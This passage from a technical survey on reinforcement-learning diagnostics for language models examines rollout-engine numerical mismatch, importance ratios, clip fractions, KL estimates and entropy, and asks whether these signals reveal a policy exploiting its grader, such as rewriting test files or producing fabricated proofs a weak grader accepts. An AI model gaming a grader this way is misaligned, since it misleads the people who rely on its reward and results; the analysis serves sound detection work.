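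Yu and colleagues express the disagreement on each token as a displacement $\varepsilon_t$, the difference between the log-odds that the trainer and the engine give the token. On a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. The second average can be that large only if a small number of tokens, in the tail of the distribution, have very large displacements.

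### Whether the gap can ruin a run by itself

Small disagreements do harm because they add a term to the update that has nothing to do with which token was better. When the trainer's own probabilities produce the samples, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all possible next tokens, since the probabilities always sum to 1. An advantage that is the same for every next token therefore has no effect on average. When the engine samples with different probabilities, the average is no longer zero:

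$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{\text{rollout}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-\nabla\,\text{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{rollout}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Li and colleagues, who take this analysis from Marek and Ryabinin, call the resulting term the drift. It equals this average gradient multiplied by the average advantage at that point in the response. The drift moves the trainer's probabilities toward the engine's if the text so far tends to lead to right answers, and away from them if it tends to lead to wrong ones. It is small at any one token but can accumulate because it recurs at every step.

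To measure how much damage this mismatch can do, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a rollout engine whose log-probabilities match those of the FSDP trainer bit for bit. VeXact and the trainer share one implementation of the model, and their kernels use fixed tiles and sum values in a fixed order regardless of batch size. This makes VeXact somewhat slower, and it is meant mainly as a reference for diagnosis.

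They then compared VeXact with vLLM under REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. REINFORCE uses each batch for a single update and has no clipping, so neither repeated updates nor the clip can hide or distort the effect of the gap. They ran the comparison on two models:

| | Mixture-of-experts run | Dense run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Training data | DAPO-Math-17k | Sanity-Test-R1D-1.5B |
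| Batch size | 512 | 64 |
| Longest response | 20,480 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Validation on AIME 2024 | every 20 steps | every 50 steps |

In the mixture-of-experts runs mentioned earlier, the training reward fell to 0.255 with vLLM and reached 0.753 with the exact engine, VeXact. The vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280. Its validation reward then fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.534. The dense model was also much less stable with vLLM than with VeXact. In both vLLM runs, gradient disturbances accompanied the reward problems.

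This is the strongest evidence that a gap alone can cause a collapse, since removing the gap also removed the collapse. It comes from only a few runs, all on mathematics. The experimenters repeated only the GRPO comparison with other random seeds, and training with the exact engine was stable with all three seeds.

The same result limits what an engineer can infer from a gap. The mixture-of-experts run sampled with vLLM from its first step and still improved for 280 steps. Nearly every run with a separate engine has some gap, whether it is healthy, collapsing or exploiting its grader, so the presence of a gap has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A change in the gap could be more informative, depending on its cause.

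### Why the gap grows

In an asynchronous run, the logged difference grows because the engine's weights fall behind the trainer's. Li and colleagues' third log-probability, from the trainer at the engine's weights, splits this difference into two parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}=\underbrace{\big(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}\big)}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}-\log\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}\big)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

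Li and colleagues tracked both parts of the gap, numerical discrepancy and policy lag, over 40 training steps on number puzzles with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. With an FP8 engine that received new weights at every step, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token. With a BF16 engine that kept its initial weights, the policy lag grew a hundredfold. With an FP8 engine that kept its initial weights, the numerical discrepancy stayed at its usual size, and by step 40 the lag reached the same value as with stale weights alone.

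The lag grows because training changes the trainer's weights. To a first approximation, a token's lag is the total change in the weights since the last synchronization, projected onto the gradient of that token's log-probability. Useful updates therefore enlarge the lag, as do updates in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues also found a feedback effect, in which the bias left by a correction enters the next update and enlarges the next lag.

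Stale weights can't explain why the gap grew in *Beyond Precision*, because its runs were fully on-policy. The trainer used each batch for one update, and the engine then sampled the next batch with the new weights. The runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Around step 300, the gap rose sharply, validation accuracy collapsed and the gradient norm climbed.

Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the gap. If the gap were random noise with a fixed size, smaller updates would not have reduced it, so its size must depend on how training has changed the weights. *Beyond Precision* suggests that late training moves the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects, perhaps because the objective is sharply curved there. This is a hypothesis, and the paper did not measure the curvature.

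A constant low learning rate slows the early, healthy part of training, so the paper proposes a schedule timed by a surge in response length. Responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter run and near step 90 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The learning rate stays at its initial value for about 1.8 times as many steps as it took to reach the surge. It then halves, and halves again after each further period of the same length, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value.

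With this schedule, the gap and the gradient norm stayed low in both models, and validation accuracy peaked higher. For the smaller model, periods of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, but a period of 250 steps only postponed it. For the larger model, a period of 160 steps worked best, and accuracy declined with 204 steps. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of one family and may not hold for others.

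Other remedies were less reliable in these runs. Training still collapsed in a similar way after a switch from BF16 to FP16, which rounds more finely. Only one of several forms of importance weighting prevented the collapse. It multiplies each token's gradient by its mismatch ratio, capped at 2. The learning-rate schedule stabilized both the FP16 run and a run in which another form of weighting had failed.

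*Beyond Precision* sums the log-probability differences over all the tokens of a response, then takes the absolute value and averages over the batch. The measured gap therefore rises with response length even if the gap per token stays the same. When responses triple in length, it grows by a factor of between about 1.7 (if the per-token gaps have random signs) and 3 (if they all have the same sign). Response length surged almost 200 steps before the gap rose sharply, so length alone is unlikely to explain the later rise. Dividing by the number of tokens would still make different stages of a run easier to compare.

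A given gap can also cause a larger error in the gradient when responses are longer. *Beyond Precision* proves that, under mild assumptions, this error is at most $C\,T^2$, where $T$ is the length of the response and $C$ depends on the largest disagreement at a single token. The bound grows with the square of the length because the text preceding each token differs more and more between the two programs as the response continues, and these differences add up over all positions. Tripling the length raises the bound ninefold, although the actual error may grow more slowly.

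The numerical part of the gap may hold steady early in training and grow later, which would reconcile the two papers' results. Li and colleagues found it steady, but they stopped at step 40, before any collapse, whereas the rise in *Beyond Precision* came near step 300 in a larger model. Applying Li and colleagues' split to a run of several hundred steps that ends in a collapse would settle the matter, but no experiment has done this.

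It is also hard to tell whether the growing gap causes the collapse or results from it. A policy that is breaking down may produce strange text, for which the trainer's and the engine's log-probabilities could differ more than usual. The learning-rate experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because smaller updates would prevent the breakdown either way. The VeXact comparison does show that the gap can be the cause, since those runs stayed stable when only the gap was removed. But an engineer who sees the gap and the collapse begin together in another run can't assume that the gap caused the collapse.

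### Large gaps without a collapse

The FP8 runs of Li and colleagues show that a large gap can be harmless if the update corrects for it. The engine's log-probabilities differed from the trainer's throughout training, and over a long response the differences added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,000 in the probability of the whole response. Score centering matched the 46.5% accuracy of training without a mismatch, because it subtracts the drift from the update. Importance weighting reached 43.2%. A run with the same engine precision but no correction ended at 26.4%.

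An engineer could not have told from the size of the gap which of these runs was in trouble. Any alarm threshold therefore depends on the correction in use, the engine's precision and the type of model. A gap of 0.02 per token would be alarming in a run that normally shows less than 0.001, but ordinary in an FP8 run. Runs of 40 steps also can't show whether a corrected run would stay healthy for thousands of steps.

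A gap that grows well beyond its usual level for the same software is better evidence of a numerical fault, but it doesn't exclude an exploit. The gap measures how much the two programs' log-probabilities for the same text differ, and the grader can be rewarding the wrong behaviour at the same time. If the training reward rises while the gap grows, the gap doesn't explain the rise, and the engineer still has to find the cause.

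A gap of exactly zero on every token rules out the mismatch as a cause, provided the engine reports the probabilities from which it sampled. Oversized updates and errors in the code that assigns rewards remain possible. A mean close to zero does not rule out the mismatch, because the extreme tokens that the LongCat team described can still be present.

### Whether an exploit can widen the gap

An exploit might enlarge the gap with no change in the software. Li and colleagues' account of the lag implies one way this could happen in an asynchronous run. A fast-spreading exploit changes the policy quickly, so the engine's old weights become outdated sooner and the gap grows. A reader could trace this growth to the lag with the third log-probability, but not with only the two usual values. An exploit that lengthens responses would also raise any measure of the gap that sums over tokens.

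The remaining route runs through the text itself. Yu and colleagues show that the mismatch ratio $k_t$ of a token satisfies

$$k_t-1=(1-p_t)\big(e^{\varepsilon_t}-1\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the displacement in log-odds. The same displacement thus moves the ratio much further when the model is unsure of the token. With a displacement of 0.5, a token of probability 0.99 has a gap of about 0.006, and a token of probability 0.2 has a gap of about 0.42, some 65 times as large. On the untrained mixture-of-experts model, the displacement itself hardly depended on confidence.

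If an exploit leads the policy to produce text to which it assigns low probability, such as an unfamiliar format or a rewritten test file, the gap should widen at first. Once the exploit dominates and the policy assigns it high probability, the gap should narrow again. Both predictions are inferences from the formula. Yu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, *Beyond Precision* and the VeXact experiments all trained on mathematics or number puzzles, and none reports the gap in a run with a known exploit, so we don't know how likely the gap is to grow during one.

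An engineer could investigate a growing gap by calculating the displacement from the two logged log-probabilities. If the displacements keep the same distribution while the gap grows, the policy has probably moved toward less certain text, and the engineer should read the responses. If the displacements spread out, the trainer and engine disagree more than before. Tokens with a probability very close to 1 need separate treatment because rounding makes their log-odds unreliable. Yu and colleagues use the displacement to set limits on importance weights but have not tested it as a diagnostic. Environments with a planted loophole, such as CHERRL and Countdown-Code, would allow such a test because they identify the exploiting responses. An engineer could then compare the gaps of exploiting and non-exploiting responses at the same step.

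## When do importance ratios, clip fractions and KL estimates warn, and when are they silent?

Importance ratios, clip fractions and KL estimates all come from the same few log-probabilities. Whether a given fault shows up in them depends largely on which version of the old policy is in the denominator of the importance ratio.

### Which fault moves which ratio

In a synchronous run, the full ratio is the update ratio multiplied by the mismatch ratio. Updates move the first and numerical differences move the second. In an asynchronous run, the engine may hold weights from several steps ago, which adds a factor for staleness:

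$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{batch}}}}_{\text{updates on this batch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{batch}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}}_{\text{staleness}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}}}_{\text{numerics}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{batch}}$ is the trainer's policy just before it starts on the batch, and $\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}$ is the trainer's policy at the engine's older weights. Suppose the three factors for one token are 1.05, 1.30 and 0.98. The ratio in the log then depends on the denominator:

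| Denominator | What the ratio includes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer, just before the batch | Updates | 1.05 |
| Trainer, at the engine's weights | Updates and staleness | 1.37 |
| Engine's stored probabilities | Updates, staleness and numerics | 1.34 |

With the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, the token is well inside in the first case and outside in the other two.

Splitting a mixed ratio requires the trainer's log-probabilities computed with the engine's weights. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that an asynchronous system may no longer have those log-probabilities. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that recomputing old probabilities uses about 25% of training compute.

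### How small gaps add up over a response

The ratio of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so the log-probability gaps add. If every token in an 8,000-token response has a gap of 0.001, the gaps sum to 8 and the response's ratio is $e^8$, or about 2,980. If the gaps are instead independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{8000}$, or about 0.89, so the ratio is typically off by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. These random gaps are typically about ten times as large as the constant one, but they change the response's ratio far less because they mostly cancel. A plot of the signed mean gap would show a constant gap that accumulates across tokens.

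Li and Liu (2025) describe the resulting trade-off between bias and variance in corrections. Weighting each token by its own ratio leaves a bias that can grow with the square of the response length, like the gradient error in *Beyond Precision*. Weighting by the ratio of the whole response removes the bias, but the variance can grow exponentially with length. If each token's ratio has a variance of 0.001, their bound grows in proportion to $1.001^{T}$ for a response of $T$ tokens, which is about 2,970 at 8,000 tokens.

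Many systems avoid such numbers by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example with the constant gap, the geometric mean is 1.001, which looks harmless on a chart. The training library Swift uses this mean for its sequence-level metrics to keep them on a similar scale to the token-level ones, according to its documentation page *Training-Inference-Mismatch*. Plotting the sum of the gaps as well shows how they accumulate.

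### Effective sample size

When a few tokens have very large ratios, they dominate a weighted average and the rest of the batch contributes little. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this as a fraction of the batch:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(\text{mean}\,\rho)^2}{\text{mean}(\rho^2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is a token's ratio. If four tokens have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, their mean is 1 and the mean of their squares is 1.75, so the ESS is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. The four tokens are then worth about 2.3 equally weighted ones. If all four ratios were 1, the ESS would be 1.

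When the mean ratio is 1, the ESS equals $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratios. Several metrics with different names therefore give the same information. Swift logs both the ESS and a chi-squared divergence, which equals $\sigma^2$ when the mean ratio is 1. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) uses $\sigma$ as its measure of mismatch.

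The ESS gave a timely warning in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on number puzzles while the engine kept its initial weights, and they weighted each token by its ratio, capped at 2. The ESS fell below one half at step 11, the same step at which the policy began to diverge from one trained on-policy. By step 30 the divergence was 152 times the usual difference between two independent on-policy runs, and the model ended at 0.5% test accuracy, against 57.6% for on-policy training. Sending fresh weights to the engine whenever the ESS fell below one half raised the average final accuracy to 36.6%, although one of the three runs still collapsed. The threshold comes from a single task and may need adjusting for others.

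The ESS misses a uniform shift in the ratios because it depends only on how unequal they are. A constant gap of 0.001 on every token leaves the token-level ESS at exactly 1 while the response's ratio reaches 2,980. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) notes that length alone does not lower the ESS either, because it averages over tokens rather than multiplying their ratios.

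Fakoor and colleagues use the effective sample size (ESS) to adjust the update. Their method, P3O, replaces the fixed clipping band with a cap equal to the batch's ESS and adds a penalty that grows as the ESS falls. They compared it with GRPO by training an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 on responses from an FP8 engine, with no stale data. By iteration 30, GRPO had fallen below the untrained model on all five mathematics benchmarks, while P3O was still above it.

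### KL to the old policy and KL to the reference model

Exact KL divergence requires the probabilities of every possible next token. Logs usually contain an estimate from the sampled tokens alone, with one of two formulas, the second of which GRPO also uses for its penalty:

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\log r$$

If the tokens come from the old policy and $r$ is the new probability divided by the old one, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. Suppose the old policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the new policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the exact divergence is 0.0204. A sample with equal numbers of As and Bs gives 0.0204 with either formula, but a sample of three As and one B gives −0.081 with $k_1$ and 0.019 with $k_3$. A true KL divergence is never negative, but a $k_1$ estimate can be, because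 $k_1$ is negative for tokens that became more probable and positive for tokens that became less probable. $k_3$ values are never negative, so they cannot cancel. For small changes, $k_3$ is about half the squared log-ratio, so a persistent log-ratio gap of 0.001 contributes only 0.0000005 and is almost undetectable.

KL to the old policy can stay flat while the policy drifts far from the reference model, because it measures only the latest movement and starts again from zero with each batch. KL to the reference model uses the same formulas but measures the total distance from a fixed starting point. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance. If each of 100 steps has a KL of $10^{-6}$ and all go in the same direction, KL to the starting point is about $10^{-2}$, or 10,000 times the value for one step. If the steps go in unrelated directions, it is only about $10^{-4}$.

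Any such estimate covers only the sampled text. Li and colleagues tested a version of their correction in which the engine kept its initial weights throughout. Two of the three runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed. The collapsed runs gave answers of about 26 tokens and scored below the untrained model, yet the KL between new and old policies on the engine's text stayed within the range of the healthy runs. The problem was in text that the outdated engine rarely produced. When they sampled from the trained policy instead, about 90% of the KL came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. Before the collapse, that share was at most 14%. An engineer with stale data should therefore also measure KL on fresh responses from the current policy.

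### Reward fell for 650 steps while KL stayed flat

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports GRPO experiments that show how a standard KL estimate can miss a numerical fault. The experiments compared VeXact, the engine that matches the trainer bit for bit, with two vLLM setups, one with recomputed old probabilities and one in bypass mode. The model was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics with a batch size of 64, mini-batches of 16 and groups of 8 responses. The trainer updated the weights several times per batch, so the ratio and the clip both affected training, unlike in the single-update REINFORCE runs.

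| Setup | Training reward | $k_1$ and $k_3$ of the clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 | Baseline |
| vLLM, recomputed | Fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, fell again after about step 1,610, near zero after about step 1,665 | Close to the baseline for about 700 steps |
| vLLM, bypass | Fell to about 0.4 in one decline, never to zero | Both rose noticeably |

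When probabilities are recomputed, the same software computes the ratio's numerator and denominator, so the mismatch cancels out. The KL estimates then measure only how far each update moved the policy. They stayed normal because the updates were of normal size, even though the policy was getting worse. The $k_1$ curve was even lower than VeXact's because positive and negative values cancelled.

To find what the KL estimates had missed, the experimenters looked at each token's contribution to the loss relative to a ratio of 1:

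$$C=-(r-1)A$$

$C$ is zero if the update leaves the token's probability unchanged. It is positive if the ratio moves against the advantage, for example if a token from a failed response becomes more probable. With an advantage of −0.58 and a ratio of 1.05, $C$ is 0.029. The experimenters computed $C$ twice for the same tokens, once with the recomputed old probabilities and once with the engine's.

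Under VeXact the two values agreed. Under vLLM, the version with the engine's probabilities stayed near zero, but the recomputed version shifted upward, more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones. The mismatch had therefore skewed the update differently depending on whether a response had scored well. A KL estimate can't show this because it pools all tokens and doesn't use their advantages. Logging the average ratio separately for positive and negative advantages would take little work, although nobody has established what difference should cause concern.

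In bypass mode, the KL estimates rose because the mismatch was part of the ratio, but the reward still fell. The paper attributes this to the gradient, which still comes from the trainer's version of the model. An update can raise a token's probability in the trainer without raising it in the engine, which generates the next responses. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that the mismatch affects GRPO's advantages, because they come from the engine's samples.

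A small test supports this explanation. The experimenters recomputed the log-probabilities of past responses after each of the first 10 updates on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With vLLM, 17.3% of the token log-probabilities had moved in the direction opposite to their advantage, compared with none with VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share the model's weights, so an update that favors one token can make another less probable even with perfect arithmetic. The result needs replication, and a test of 10 early updates can't show that these wrong movements caused the later decline.

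The same paper's comparison of corrections is another reason to log the mismatch ratio separately. Discarding responses with a large accumulated mismatch ratio led to higher rewards than discarding those with a large full ratio. With each token's mismatch weight also capped at 2, the run followed VeXact closely. The choice between $k_1$ and $k_3$ for accumulating the mismatch made little difference. So a KL estimate can be useful if it compares the trainer with the sampler, unlike the estimates that stayed flat, which compared the trainer with itself.

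### What the clip fraction depends on

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a very high clip fraction to stale data or a large policy step, and Lambert's table also lists zero as unhealthy. Both readings assume a particular setup, and four settings can change the clip fraction without making the run more or less healthy.

The number of updates per batch matters most. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities and then makes a single update, the old and current policies are identical when it computes the loss, so every ratio is 1 and the clip fraction is zero. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this fact to drop the clip from the GRPO formula. With four updates per batch, the first still has a clip fraction of zero. If 8% of tokens are clipped in each of the other three, the logged average is 6%. Switching that run to one update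 per batch would lower the figure to 0% without making the run any healthier.

The choice of denominator in the importance ratio can make the clip fraction nonzero even on the first update. In bypass mode, the first ratio is the mismatch ratio, and a token leaves the band of 0.8 to 1.2 if its log-probability gap is above 0.18 or below −0.22. A typical FP8 gap of 0.02 is far too small to move a token outside the band. The tokens outside it are mostly low-confidence ones, as Yu and colleagues note about fixed thresholds in general. The clip fraction in bypass mode could therefore rise because the policy has become less certain, with no change in the numerics.

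The width of the band and the unit of clipping go together. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual settings for several methods:

| Method | Unit of clipping | Band |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| DAPO | Token | 0.8 to 1.28 |
| GSPO | Response (geometric mean) | 0.9997 to 1.0004 |

In bypass mode, the constant gap of 0.001 gives every token a ratio of 1.001, so PPO clips none of them. GSPO clips every response with a positive advantage, because 1.001 is above its upper limit. If half of the responses have positive advantages, the clip fraction is 0% under PPO and 50% under GSPO.

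Engineers should also check what the software counts as clipped. Counting every ratio outside the band overstates clipping, because clipping acts only above the band when the advantage is positive and only below it when the advantage is negative. verl also drops tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio above 3. Swift's `clipped_frac` metric is the share of samples that its mismatch correction has truncated or masked. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that tokens beyond the limit have no policy gradient, but the penalty for leaving the reference model still acts on them.

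An engineer should compare a clip fraction with earlier values from the same configuration. A sudden rise above those values shows that the importance ratios are spreading out, but the ratio's denominator determines whether policy updates, staleness or numerical error could have caused it.

### Corrections for staleness can fail under numerical error

Clipping limits the harm from a policy that has moved too far since the engine sampled the data. Marek and Ryabinin tested whether it also protects against numerical error by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with two kinds of mismatch. In one experiment the engine received new weights only every 64 steps, and in the other it ran at 8-bit integer precision. Training with PPO and DAPO, which both rely on clipping, withstood the stale weights but collapsed with the 8-bit engine. It also collapsed when the researchers added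 fixed random noise to the engine's weights.

Marek and Ryabinin trace the instability to the drift, the term that the mismatch adds to the update. For example, suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the engine gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If a single logit $z$ sets the trainer's probability of A, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Both tokens earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. But the engine samples A more often, so the average update is $0.6\times0.5-0.4\times0.5=0.1$ in favor of A. The engine then receives the new weights but still has the same error, so later updates keep favoring A.

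Score centering subtracts this average from every token's gradient. In general, with $s_v$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $v$ and $q_v$ for the engine's probability, the update for a sampled token $y$ changes from $A\,s_y$ to

$$A\Big(s_y-\sum_v q_v s_v\Big)$$

In the example, the gradients become +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, and their average under the engine is zero. The engine has to report log-probabilities for more tokens than the sampled one, but the 128 most probable are enough. Marek and Ryabinin fill in the rest from the trainer, and their runs took at most 1% longer than the baselines.

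Under the largest weight noise, only runs with score centering were stable. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the benefit of score centering depended on how severe the numerical error was. With an FP8 engine, even the uncorrected run trained stably and reached 58% training accuracy. When the engine also stored its attention cache (its intermediate results for earlier tokens) in a 4-bit floating-point format, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and capped importance weights reached 51%. With 8-bit integer arithmetic and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, capped weights 12% and every other method less than 5%. Many of the weaker methods were run only once. The experimenters chose severe mismatches and responses of at most about 1,000 tokens as a stand-in for longer training with milder errors.

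With stale weights, score centering worked better combined with importance weights than alone. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern, but their PPO runs contradict the finding that clipping still works under staleness. With stale weights, PPO ended at 0% accuracy with or without the clip. They attribute the conflict to the ratio's denominator. Their PPO runs divided by the trainer's probabilities just before the batch, so the ratio did not capture the staleness and clipping had no effect on it. When they instead divided by the engine's probabilities, clipped that ratio and added centering, accuracy under staleness was 31.7%.

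This explains the stale runs but only partly explains the 8-bit ones. Marek and Ryabinin used the engine's stored probabilities as the denominator, which puts numerical error inside the ratio too, and PPO still collapsed. They attribute this to the clip being designed for ratios that come from policy movement. When numerical error pushes a token outside the clipping range, PPO discards a gradient that the optimizer had not yet overused. Clipping therefore does not protect a run against numerical faults, whichever denominator the ratio uses.

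### What normal readings say about an exploit

An exploit can affect these signals only through the changes it causes in the policy, and those changes can be small at every step.

Suppose an exploit depends on one token with a probability of 1%. If each step multiplies that probability by 1.02, it reaches 50% after about 198 steps, and the importance ratio stays near 1.02 throughout. Even a fast exploit can stay within the clip range. In the CHERRL run where the share of responses with rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, the share grew by an average factor of about 1.06 per step. If the exploit involves several tokens, each ratio can be even closer to 1. Growth differs between prompts, so some tokens may leave the clip range, but the clip fraction need not be unusual.

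KL to the reference model can also stay low. If a model already exploits the grader in 1% of its responses and training raises this to 100% without changing anything else, the KL is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 for a whole response. In a 1,000-token response, that averages 0.0046 per token. The KL is the same when a model goes from solving a problem honestly in 1% of its attempts to doing so every time.

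The KL penalty in the objective doesn't separate the two cases either. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, starts from a general formula for the policy that best balances reward against the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

If an exploit and an honest solution are equally probable under the reference model, only the grader's score determines which becomes more common. A weak grader may give both the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed grader cannot distinguish. The optimal policy then produces both equally often, at the same KL.

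A high KL is not proof of an exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained against a reward model designed to avoid overestimates performed well despite diverging far from its reference model. Runs with similar reward-model scores can also differ in true reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the experimenters periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. In theory this is equivalent to a single stage with a weaker KL penalty, and the reward model's scores were in a similar range, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements.

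As with the log-probability gap, the mismatch experiments include no run with a known exploit, so there is little direct evidence on how often exploits disturb these signals. A large mismatch ratio is still a reason to investigate the software, and a surge in the update ratio shows that the policy is changing quickly. But that surge can come from rapid learning of a loophole or a skill, or from an excessive learning rate, and normal readings are no reason to trust the grader.

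## What do entropy and gradient norm say about the cause?

Entropy and gradient norm each describe a single policy, so they avoid the choice of denominator that complicates importance ratios. Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token, and the gradient norm measures the size of the gradient computed from a batch. Both change during healthy training, so an engineer needs to know which changes are unusual.

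### How updates lower entropy

At one position in a text, where the policy gives token $v$ the probability $\pi(v)$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

Two equally probable tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.056. Training logs show the average entropy over all sampled tokens.

An update changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Cui, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived the effect of a small logit change $\Delta z(v)$ on entropy:

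$$\Delta H\approx-\text{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

Entropy falls when tokens that were already probable gain the most. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.500. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.478, while raising the second's by 0.1 instead increases it to 0.522.

In policy-gradient training, the logit change is proportional to the advantage. verl's *Recipe* (2025) for the method explains that rewarding a likely token therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the approximation on neighboring checkpoints and found that, excluding failed training, it predicted the direction of the entropy change in 95.5%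 of cases.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to runs that did nothing to preserve entropy:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $R$ is performance on validation problems, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The runs started from eleven open models in four families and had no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. For a run with a starting entropy of 0.3, the formula also predicts 76% of the eventual gain when entropy has fallen by 73%, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. It predicts a performance ceiling of $b-a$, which the model reaches when its entropy falls to zero.

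A steep early fall in entropy is therefore normal in a successful run. But the fitted curve doesn't apply to training methods that control entropy. Cui and colleagues proposed two such methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. After entropy in the GRPO baseline had leveled off, entropy with KL-Cov stayed more than ten times as high. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% over seven mathematics benchmarks with KL-Cov and 45.8% with GRPO.

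Low entropy can also accompany good results. Yu, Li and Wu trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods, one run each. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the MATH500 problems. The six methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy.

### Why a falling curve is ambiguous

The covariance formula includes a response's advantage but not the reason for it. Whether a policy settles on a good method or an exploit template, it moves probability toward rewarded tokens and usually loses entropy.

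An exploit's effect on average entropy depends on how much text it changes. If the exploit depends on one token whose probability rises from 1% to 99%, the entropy at that position climbs from 0.056 to 0.69 and then falls back. In a 1,000-token response, this adds at most about 0.0006 to the average, too little to see on a chart. A template that replaces varied solutions changes most positions and can lower the average sharply. An exploit that pads responses with arbitrary text could raise it.

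The average can also fall because a larger share of responses succeed. If $p$ is the share that pass the grader, then for a given prompt

$$H_{\text{average}}=p\,H_{\text{passing}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{failing}}$$

Average entropy can fall because more responses pass, even if neither passing nor failing responses become more predictable. For example, if passing responses have an entropy of 0.2 and failing ones 0.4, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 80% lowers the average from 0.36 to 0.24. Yu, Li and Wu found higher entropy in failing responses at all 12 checkpoints they compared. In a stricter comparison using only prompts with enough responses of both kinds, the difference was statistically clear at 10 of the 12.

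Logging the two entropies separately would remove this ambiguity. If the entropy of passing responses stays level while the average falls, the mix of responses has probably changed. If the entropy of passing responses also falls, those responses have become more predictable, and someone has to read them to see whether they share a sound method or a loophole.

Entropy can change even when the reward contains no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random rewards and found that the clipping limits changed entropy, on average over three seeds. If the clipping band for the ratio of new to old probability is 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because it would need a probability of 1.08, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore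 mainly limits increases in the probability of rare tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly protects rare tokens from further decreases, which raises entropy. Changing the band during a run is therefore likely to change the entropy trend by itself.

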